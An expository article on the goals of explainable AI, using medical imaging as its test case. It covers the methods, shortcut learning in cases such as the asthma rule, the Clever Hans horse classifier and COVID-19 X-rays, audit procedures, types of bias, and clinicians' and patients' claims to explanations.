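# What explainable AI is for: bias detection, transparency, safety and causal understanding, with medical imaging as the test case

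## What explainable AI is and the goals set for it

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research and methods meant to help people understand how an AI system reaches its outputs. The system is usually a machine-learning model, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a hospital might use a model that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia and returns a number, such as 0.7, without an explanation. XAI tries to give developers more information for deciding whether such a model is fit to release, and radiologists more information for deciding how to act on its score.

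Medical imaging has become a common test case for explainable AI. Radiologists can often point to the diseased part of an image, so researchers can check an explanation against it.

### Why a trained network is opaque

Deep neural networks do most of the automated image reading. Such a network passes the brightness of every pixel through a long series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple function to each sum, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs the score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the scores on the training images agree with their labels.

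Anyone who has the network's file can print every weight and, in principle, redo the calculations on paper, but the calculations are not in terms that a person thinks in. Whatever the network has learned about fluid in the lung is spread across a great many weights, each of which also takes part in calculations about ribs, hearts and film quality. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a much-used survey, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) trace the label "black box" to the networks' hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Buchholz (2022) points out in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that experts, like laymen, often do not know why these methods succeed or fail.

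If a model adds up points for age, fever and two blood tests, a doctor can follow it from start to finish and see how changing any item would affect the result. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable because people can read its structure directly, without a separate explanation. Some of them think high-stakes decisions should rest only on models of this kind. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a model after training. Most methods for explaining image networks are post hoc.

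### From MYCIN to DARPA

The demand for explanations is older than deep networks. MYCIN, built by a Stanford group in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, stored its medical knowledge as if–then rules. Under one rule, roughly, if an organism was Gram-negative and round, the program concluded with a certainty of 0.8 that it was *Neisseria*. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the program's developers, recounts that Edward Shortliffe had added a command to display the current rule for debugging, and the group then noticed that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In 1973 Gorry, an MIT researcher working on a program for kidney disease, argued in an essay that a program for experts had to give its reasons in terms a physician could understand, so that the physician could find and correct a wrong step.

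The later version of MYCIN had two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample session in which the program asks, as its fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program shows the rule it is applying. Under this rule, because the organism's stain, shape and oxygen needs are already known, a "no" would point to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the larger goal of identifying the organism. When the user asks HOW the program established the Gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user answered.

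In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a consultation program from −2 to +2. They rated the program's ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, which put it among the unimportant demands. More than half of the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the sample was not random. A survey of preferences also cannot show whether explanations improve decisions.

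The MYCIN chapter gives five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Persuasion deserves some suspicion, since an explanation can persuade a physician whether or not the advice is right. The developers also found that MYCIN could display a rule but could not justify it, a limitation that persists today. Clancey, in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, argued that justifying such a rule requires a deeper model of the disease, which the program did not contain. Explaining what a program does with its inputs is different from explaining why the world is that way, and MYCIN could do only the first.

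Early rule-based systems could show users the rules that had produced their advice, but a neural network has no such rules to display. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on this problem that gave the field much of its current shape. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. Of the programme's eleven teams, some modified deep networks to learn more explainable features, others looked for models with a more readable structure, and others probed a black box from outside to infer an approximate model of it.

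The programme was meant to serve end users, such as an intelligence analyst whose software flags some activity for investigation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), the programme's slides, lists questions that this user should be able to answer, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" DARPA also held that no automatic measure could establish that an explanation works. Its evaluation plan had people do tasks with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and compared the results with those from an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

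### How the methods work

An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap) is a picture that scores each part of an image by how much it influenced the model's output. The oldest recipe uses the gradient. Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on image $x$, and $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$. The map gives that pixel the value

$$s_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

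which is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. On a chest X-ray such a map might light up along the edge of a lung opacity, a pale patch where the film should show dark, air-filled lung. The formula describes tiny changes only. If a large opacity has already pushed the score close to its ceiling, a little more brightness makes no difference, and the gradient there can be near zero although the opacity is the whole reason for the score.

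Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a late layer of an image network. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids, each with high values wherever some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image. On a brain scan, this produces a blurry highlighted area, ideally over the tumour.

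LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the network's interior. It cuts the image into patches, hides random selections of them, and records the network's score each time. Then it fits a simple linear model to those records, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The model's coefficients become the scores of the features, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) sets out. For a photograph of a mole, LIME might give the mole's ragged border a coefficient of 0.3 and a ruler beside it 0.2. A dermatologist would want to know that the ruler may have influenced the network's score.

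SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's question was how to divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the prediction. With $N$ for the set of features and $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

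$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The value of feature $i$ is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The values always add up to the difference between the score with every feature and the score with none. Calculating them exactly requires a score for every subset of features, which means more than a million scores for 20 image regions, so the software uses approximations such as sampling.

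Attribution maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but a radiologist who sees a bright patch over a knee joint still has to guess what about the joint mattered. Concept-based explanations are meant to name the features behind the output, such as a bone spur and a narrowed joint space in a knee the model grades as arthritic. Another option is to show similar cases, such as displaying a suspicious mass on a mammogram next to the training images that the network represents most similarly, with their biopsy results.

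A counterfactual image is an altered version of a model's input that shows what would change the output. For example, a second network might redraw a chest X-ray with a slightly smaller heart, so that the first model's score for "enlarged heart" drops below the threshold. In Buchholz's verbal equivalent, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have secured the loan. According to the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), radiology research has used counterfactual images alongside saliency maps and Grad-CAM.

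The last approach is to analyse the network's internal features, the patterns of activity in its layers. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts this activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly. If these are all X-rays with a pacemaker, the network probably represents pacemakers, and researchers next switch that feature off to see whether the diagnosis changes.

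### The tag and the opacity

An invented example shows how two reasonable methods can disagree. Suppose a model scores X-rays for pneumonia based on two things in the image, a lung opacity and a tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its films.

| | No tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| **No opacity** | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Opacity** | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The patient's film has both the tag and the opacity, and the score is 0.7. One way to explain the score is to remove each feature in turn and measure the change. Removing the tag lowers the score by 0.3, to 0.4, and removing the opacity lowers it by 0.1, to 0.6.

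The Shapley calculation averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. The tag adds 0.5 if it comes first (from 0.1 to 0.6) and 0.3 if it comes second (from 0.4 to 0.7), so its value is 0.4. The opacity adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.6, the difference between 0.1 and 0.7.

Both methods rank the tag first, but removal gives the two features 0.3 and 0.1, while Shapley gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Both results are correct. They differ because the features overlap, so each adds less when the other is already there. Removal leaves the overlap out of both values, which is why they add up to only 0.4, while Shapley splits it evenly. *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a paper on nuclear fusion experiments, warns that a Shapley value is NOT the change in prediction after removing a feature. Here, reading the tag's Shapley value of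 0.4 as the drop in score from erasing it would overstate that drop by a third.

Both methods also require the analyst to choose whether to replace the tag with a black square, a blur or a patch of plausible background, because the pixels there must have some value. The network may respond differently to each.

The tag is a shortcut (or spurious signal), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the condition. Shortcuts arise easily, for example when one hospital contributes mostly severe cases and tags all its films. A network that scores tagged films higher will then do well in training and on test images from the same hospitals. External validation means testing a model on data from places or patients that its developers did not use to build it. It may show a fall in accuracy, but the fall alone will not identify the tag as the cause.

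A heatmap for this film that highlighted the opacity but not the tag in the corner would satisfy a radiologist, but it would be misleading because the tag contributed more to the model's prediction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person or matches expert annotations. An explanation can have either without the other, so a map that highlighted the tag would look wrong but be more useful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that a heatmap may overlap a lesion merely because of image structure or preprocessing. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for brain tumours in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, and ask researchers to report agreement with the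 lesion and the model's reliance as separate results. Researchers also disagree about how to test faithfulness.

An explanation can be only partly faithful, even in a simple case. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide faithfulness into soundness (the explanation is true to the model) and completeness (it contains enough to compute the output for a given input). The Shapley values above are incomplete. For a tag alone, adding 0.4 to the starting value of 0.1 gives 0.5, but the model's output is 0.6.

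### What people want explanations for

By 2019, researchers had set many goals for explainable AI. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed about 400 publications, sorted the stated goals under nine headings, and noted almost no full agreement among the papers on what an explainable model should achieve. "Informativeness", meaning information that helps a person relate the model's answer to their own decision, had by far the most references. Fairness had 14, trustworthiness nine, and causality, meaning finding out what causes what, seven. Only privacy had fewer. Safety was not one of the headings. The counts reflect which goals researchers chose to mention, so they are weak evidence of what explanations can do. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also cautioned that a model learns correlations, so an explanation of it can at most suggest a causal link for other methods to test.

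*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five groups whose interests the goals of explainable AI serve. Users, such as doctors, want a system they can work with and trust to the right degree. Developers want to check that the system works as they intended. Affected parties, such as patients, want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers, such as a hospital's management, need staff to accept the system and the law to permit it. Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable when things go wrong. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another. A patient, for example, could not use the thousand heatmaps that help a developer check whether a model relies on shortcuts.

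Their literature table shows that, as of 2021, claims about the benefits of explanations were far ahead of the evidence. For trust, the most common goal, they list 67 publications that said explanations would help but did not test it. Another 11 did test it, and two of those found clear support. Seven publications named safety and 17 named scientific insight, but none of these tested the claim empirically. There have been many more experiments since.

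Trust must be "to the right degree" because people make too little use of a system's help when they distrust it and stop checking its advice when they trust it too much. An explanation that raises trust whether or not the advice is right would worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

Markus and colleagues gave three reasons to want explanations in health care: to verify other properties of a model, such as fairness or robustness; to manage social interaction, since clinicians have to justify decisions to colleagues and patients; and to discover new insights, such as for drug development. They cautioned that explanations cannot guarantee that a model is fair or robust, and that the time needed to design and use them may outweigh the benefit once a model has been shown to work well enough. They recommended external validation, reports on data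 quality, and regulation as complements to explanations.

### What an explanation can and cannot supply

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, think that such lists mistakenly treat every goal as a property of explanations. They sort the goals by what each one constrains. Fairness and safety constrain the AI system, faithfulness constrains the explanation method, trust concerns the people who use the system, and accountability concerns institutions. On this view, an explanation can help people find out whether a system is fair or safe, but it cannot make the system so. Someone who discovers the hospital tag with a heatmap still has to clean the data or retrain the model to correct the score. Langer and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction between whether a system is fair and whether a person can know if it is.

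Zhang and colleagues also argue that the goals have an order. They draw them as a graph in which an arrow from one goal to another means that the first must hold before anyone can meaningfully pursue the second. Higher goals such as trust and accountability depend on more basic properties, including faithfulness. If a hospital makes a radiologist responsible for catching a model's errors, the radiologist needs to know enough about how the model reached its score to do this. If the explanation of that process is wrong, the radiologist is still responsible but lacks the means to act.

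The researchers based the graphs on their own judgement and a reading of the literature, and they say that large-scale empirical tests are still missing. In their graph for human oversight, the robustness of the AI system depends on the robustness of the explanation method. This link looks doubtful, because a model can be robust to noisy images without anybody explaining it, and Markus and colleagues had stressed that such properties do not require explainability.

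The dependence on faithfulness is stronger, though it has an exception. A heatmap that reliably marks lesions could help a tired radiologist even if the network based its score on something else. But the map would then be working as a lesion detector and would give the radiologist no reason to believe or disbelieve the score, which was the purpose of the explanation.

If goals differ in kind, so must the tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed that an evaluation should match the claim it supports, and described three levels:

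- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real experts on the real task. The example in *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) is to have doctors make diagnoses with the system's help and compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people on a simplified task, such as guessing from the explanation what the model will predict. It is useful when, as *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes, the target group is hard to recruit.
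- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no human subjects. A researcher computes a number instead, for instance the overlap between a heatmap and a lesion outline.

The third level requires the fewest resources, but hospitals care about the first. Some studies do involve clinicians. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) tested textual, visual and combined explanations with 33 physicians and examined how incorrect AI diagnoses affected their decisions. A good overlap score cannot replace evidence of how physicians respond.

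### Four goals and four questions

The longer lists of goals for explainable AI reduce to four main purposes. Explanations are supposed to expose flawed data and biased models, and to inform the people who use a system or are affected by its decisions. They should also prevent harm by letting someone notice an error before it affects a patient. Finally, they might teach people how the world works, if a model has learned something about a disease that its makers did not know.

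Few people object to these aims. Opinion divides over whether explanations achieve them, and over whether testing or a simpler model would do the job better. Most of that dispute turns on four questions:

1. Do explanations show what the model actually uses? A heatmap that would look much the same for a different model cannot support any of the four goals.
2. Do explanations reveal flaws that nobody suspected? A developer who already suspects the hospital tag can erase it and compare scores, with no heatmap at all. The harder case is the developer who has never thought about tags.
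3. Do explanations help clinicians catch the system's errors? They might equally make a wrong answer more convincing.
4. When does explaining a model show what causes a disease? The tag raises the pneumonia score by more than the opacity does, and no one ever caught pneumonia from a tag.

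## The case for explanations as a test of data and models

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on test images set aside before training. Those images come from the same pool as the training images, so any flaw in the pool ends up in both sets. Advocates of using explanations to check models argue that such a test cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut also improves accuracy on the test images.

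### Why a shortcut raises the test score

In another version of the hospital tag example, with new invented numbers, half of the films in a pool show pneumonia. The tag appears on 90% of the pneumonia films and 10% of the others. An opacity appears on 80% of the pneumonia films and 20% of the others, and within each group the tag and the opacity occur independently. A model that uses only the lungs is right 80% of the time, and one that uses only the tag is right 90% of the time. The tag-only model will do about as well on the test films, since a random split leaves the tag about equally common in the training and test sets.

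A model that used both features could not exceed 90% accuracy. A tag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and an opacity multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while the absence of either divides the odds by the same factor. The tag outweighs the opacity whenever the two disagree, so the most accurate diagnosis for this pool follows the tag on every film. At a hospital that prints no tags, the same model would clear every patient, because even with an opacity its estimated odds would be only 4/9, a probability of 0.31.

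Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, produced this effect on purpose with microscope images of skin tissue. They drew a small red square in the corner of every image that contained cancer, and their network scored 100% on the test images. Another network also scored 100% at telling melanoma from other skin cancers, with all the melanoma slides from one collection and all the rest from another. When the researchers prepared the data better by evening out the colours of the two collections, a network on the same task scored lower, at 94.3%.

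### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known real case is older than deep learning. In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.)

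A less accurate program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the doctors about it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the website of the AAAS, an American scientific society. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent home the patients whom intensive care had been saving.

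More test data of the same kind would not have helped. The asthmatics in the test set had also received intensive care, so predictions that they were low-risk matched their outcomes.

The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing that feature. But they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned to send them home.

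Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a model that people can read:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death and each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, such as age, which a doctor can inspect on a graph. The last sum covers ten pairs of features, each shown as a coloured grid. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are harder to read.

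The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert could set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the risk, which the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, but had not yet confirmed it. The heart-rate curve also revealed that no patient in the records had a heart rate between 40 and 120, because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero.

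Whether the asthma term is a defect depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and asthmatics die less often under that care. A doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know the patient's risk without it. The model's test accuracy is the same for both uses. The case gives weaker support to post hoc methods, because the researchers found the flaw by reading a model's own rules. Advocates of readable models cite the case in support of those models.

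### The horse and the copyright tag

A founding case for post hoc explanations is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the small edge patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear model. On horses, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the deep network 81.6% in average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the horse pictures above the rest. The difference was not statistically significant.

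The researchers explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score and hands it back through the model, layer by layer. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the score.

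The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. When the researchers edited the tag out of one such picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier classified it as a horse. Other researchers had used this benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tag. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

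Anyone comparing overall accuracy would have chosen the deep network, the sounder model, because it beat the Fisher vector classifier by 12 percentage points across all 20 categories. But nobody could have spotted the problem from the horse score alone, and a small deficit in other categories would not have led anyone to check the corners of the images.

The same study has a second case that I'd expect to be more famous than it is.

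Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program to sort them. It shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, clusters them by similarity, and shows a person the few groups that stand clearly apart. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into four such groups: horse and rider, a tag on an upright picture, a tag on a wide picture, and the wooden hurdles of show jumping.

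The program then found a flaw in the deep network, the model that had done well on horses. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the edge. In aeroplane pictures, this added strips of plain blue sky, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand and missed the flaw. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

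### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In 2020 several groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these groups had taken all their positive films from one source and all their negative films from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the disease perfectly, a situation called worst-case confounding. To study this problem, they built a similar dataset from 408 positive films, which other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative films from a single American hospital.

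They began with external validation. They assembled a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. AUC fell from about 0.99 on films from the training source to between 0.70 and 0.76 on films from the other source, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Simpler models showed the same drop, as did a test that counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

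The drop did not identify the cause, so the researchers turned to attribution maps. They used expected gradients, a method that avoids the plain gradient's failure when a score is near its ceiling. It blends the patient's film $x$ with a reference film $x'$ and averages the gradient over many blends:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha}\!\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

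where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the patient, the edges of the film and the diaphragm.

Next, the researchers trained two generative networks to redraw negative films as positive ones and vice versa. The networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders. Because they had learned from the two collections of films and not from the classifier, their changes showed what a classifier *could* use. The classifier reliably changed its answer on the redrawn films, so the changes included features it relied on, but this result didn't show which ones.

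Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited films by hand. In one pair, they swapped the side markers, the letters in the corner, between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, from −13.86 to −0.01, so the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. The positive film's log odds fell by 5.63, which was not enough to change the diagnosis. As a baseline, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to sit in positive films, also raised the score.

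The researchers conclude that testing a model at another hospital is not enough, and they call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and some differences in patient positioning recurred in both datasets. Shortcuts of this kind still work in external validation and inflate the score. Their evidence supports using both external tests and explanations, since the external test measured the size of the problem and the explanations suggested where to look. The researchers had suspected the data from the start, so the study is weaker evidence that explanations reveal flaws nobody has thought of.

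### How an audit works

These studies share a procedure, although none of them carried out every step:

1. **Explain many cases.** A model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, as Joseph Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington. Problems become clear only over many images.
2. **Group the explanations.** A program can cluster heatmaps, or people can count how often each feature appears.
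3. **Have an expert name the pattern.** A radiologist can say whether a bright patch near the diaphragm has anything to do with the disease.
4. **Alter the suspected feature** and leave the rest of the image alone.
5. **Measure the change in output** and compare it with the effect of random changes of the same size.
6. **Repair the data or the model,** for example by cropping out the markers or collecting positive and negative films at the same hospitals. Then retrain and repeat the audit.

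Steps 4 and 5 need no explanation method. Explanations provide the list of suspect features to test. The later steps give some protection against a misleading heatmap, because an edit will show when the model does not use a listed feature. But edits cannot identify a suspect feature that the explanations missed.

The fullest example is an audit of five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023). For each classifier, the researchers trained generative networks to redraw a photograph of a lesion in two versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant, changing only what affected its score. Two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They recorded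 which image looked more like melanoma and how the two differed. The comparisons covered thousands of images.

The most common difference was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The classifiers also responded to hair, brown spots and the pinkness of the surrounding skin. Hair may hint at where on the body a lesion is, so its use is debatable. Pinkness often covered the whole picture evenly, which suggested that lighting or camera settings caused it. To check, the researchers digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images. A pinker tint made the classifier DeepDerm give more benign scores and the app Scanoma more malignant ones, which matched the dermatologists' notes.

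They checked only colour this way, because no reliable tool could add or remove most of the other features without changing something else. They also did not examine the training data. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the audit's senior researchers, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might have seen many melanomas that happened to be on hairy skin. A developer with access to the training images could test this guess about the cause.

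The choice of explanation affects how clearly a fault shows. In the experiment with two slide collections, Sauter and colleagues found that heatmaps vaguely highlighted the lower edge of the image, which suggested a fault but didn't show what it was. They also tried a concept-based method that cuts images into patches, groups the patches by how the network represents them, and estimates how each group affects the output. It returned a single concept, and every patch in it came from the same collection. The researchers admit, though, that a person might not recognise the problem from the patches at first. Earlier work by Schmitt and colleagues had shown that networks can pick up such hidden variables, including the slide preparation and the scanner, even when nobody has introduced them deliberately.

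More recent audit tools rely on generated images. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, present a Google framework in which experts from several disciplines review the images. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) introduces MoPaDi, a tool that makes counterfactual images of cancer slides. The paper warns that heatmaps can lead people to overestimate a model, because viewers tend to see what they expect.

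### Three faults called bias

Researchers use the word "bias" for at least three faults, and explanations are not equally good at finding them.

Explanations are best suited to finding shortcuts, because the model uses the wrong feature and a faithful explanation can in principle show it. A heatmap is enough if the feature has a location, as a tag does. But *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray can also act as shortcuts. These are properties of the whole image, so a heatmap has no region to highlight, and a counterfactual image is more likely to show them.

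A second fault is that the training data contain too few people from some group. Counting the patients in each group and comparing error rates is an easier and more direct way to find this than using explanations, which describe what a model uses rather than what it couldn't learn from the data. Explanations can still help show how the errors arise. In the skin-lesion audit, darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards "malignant" on ordinary photographs. The effect was most prominent in a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. Earlier research had found that such classifiers do worse on dark skin, and DeGrave and colleagues suggest this effect is part of the reason.

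Prejudiced labels are the hardest to detect. Suppose doctors at a hospital have often dismissed women's chest pain, so its records miss some of their heart attacks. A model trained on those records will underestimate women's risk, but its test score will look fine because the test labels have the same gaps. If sex is one of the inputs, an explanation can show that being female lowers the predicted risk, but not whether the women were healthier or the doctors missed their heart attacks. In the asthma case, too, the recorded deaths reflected the care patients had received as well as how ill they were. The project team questioned the asthma rule because it was surprising, and the doctors could then explain it, whereas a rule that matched a common prejudice would probably have surprised nobody.

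## The case for explanations owed to clinicians and patients

Auditors use explanations to find faults, so an audit's worth depends on what they find. Some defenders of explainable AI argue instead that people have a right to the reasons for decisions that affect them, whether or not those reasons ever improve a diagnosis.

Suppose two clinics use equally accurate software to help decide which patients with a lung nodule need a biopsy, and both get the same medical results. At the first, the radiologist can tell a patient that the score was high because the nodule has a ragged edge and has grown since last year, while the radiologist at the second can only report that the score was high. On the view that patients are entitled to an explanation, the second clinic wrongs its patients because it asks them to accept a biopsy for a reason that nobody can give them.

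### Answering for a decision and consenting to it

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, judged opaque decision-support systems by four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They concluded that explainability is necessary. Some of their arguments rest on predictions that experiments could refute, for example that explanations will help doctors catch more errors, but their arguments about responsibility and consent don't.

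A doctor who follows a system's advice has to answer for it to the patient, to colleagues and perhaps to a court, even if she did not make the judgement herself. If she disagrees with the system, she must decide whether to defer to it. Amann and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Grote, argue that an opaque system gives her too little reason to defer. They fear that doctors will defer anyway because following the machine protects them from blame.

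Patients can consent to a procedure only if they understand its nature and risks. Amann and colleagues give the example of an MRI scan, for which a patient needs to understand the core principles and risks but not every detail. They argue that a doctor cannot explain even that much about an opaque AI system. A patient who later learned that a recommendation came from such a system could fairly ask for an explanation that the doctor could not give. The system might also optimize for a goal the patient doesn't share, such as longer survival when she cares more about suffering less.

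The last worry is real, but it's a weak argument for explaining individual outputs, because the developer knows what outcome the system was trained to predict and can state it in one line of the manual.

Laboratory tests are a harder comparison for the entitlement view. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test but cannot explain why one sample gave the result it did, and patients routinely consent to treatment based on such results. Amann and colleagues themselves use this comparison to distinguish first-level explainability, which covers how a system reaches conclusions in general, from second-level explainability, which covers the features that mattered for one prediction. If consent to treatment after a blood test needs only the first level, consent alone cannot justify demanding the second.

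The researchers demand more explanation from AI because they think more is possible. Doctors do rely on treatments without knowing why they work, but the researchers don't think this excuses withholding an explanation that somebody could provide. They would accept good performance alone only where explanation is impossible. The duty to explain therefore depends on having an explanation method that works, and whether one exists is disputed.

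Two years later, some of the same researchers were more cautious. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, studied a system that helps emergency dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest during a phone call. They concluded that the value of explainability depends on technical feasibility, how well the explainable algorithm has been validated, the setting, the system's role in the decision and who uses it. For example, a dispatcher with seconds to act has little time to consider an explanation, but the caller's family might want one the next day.

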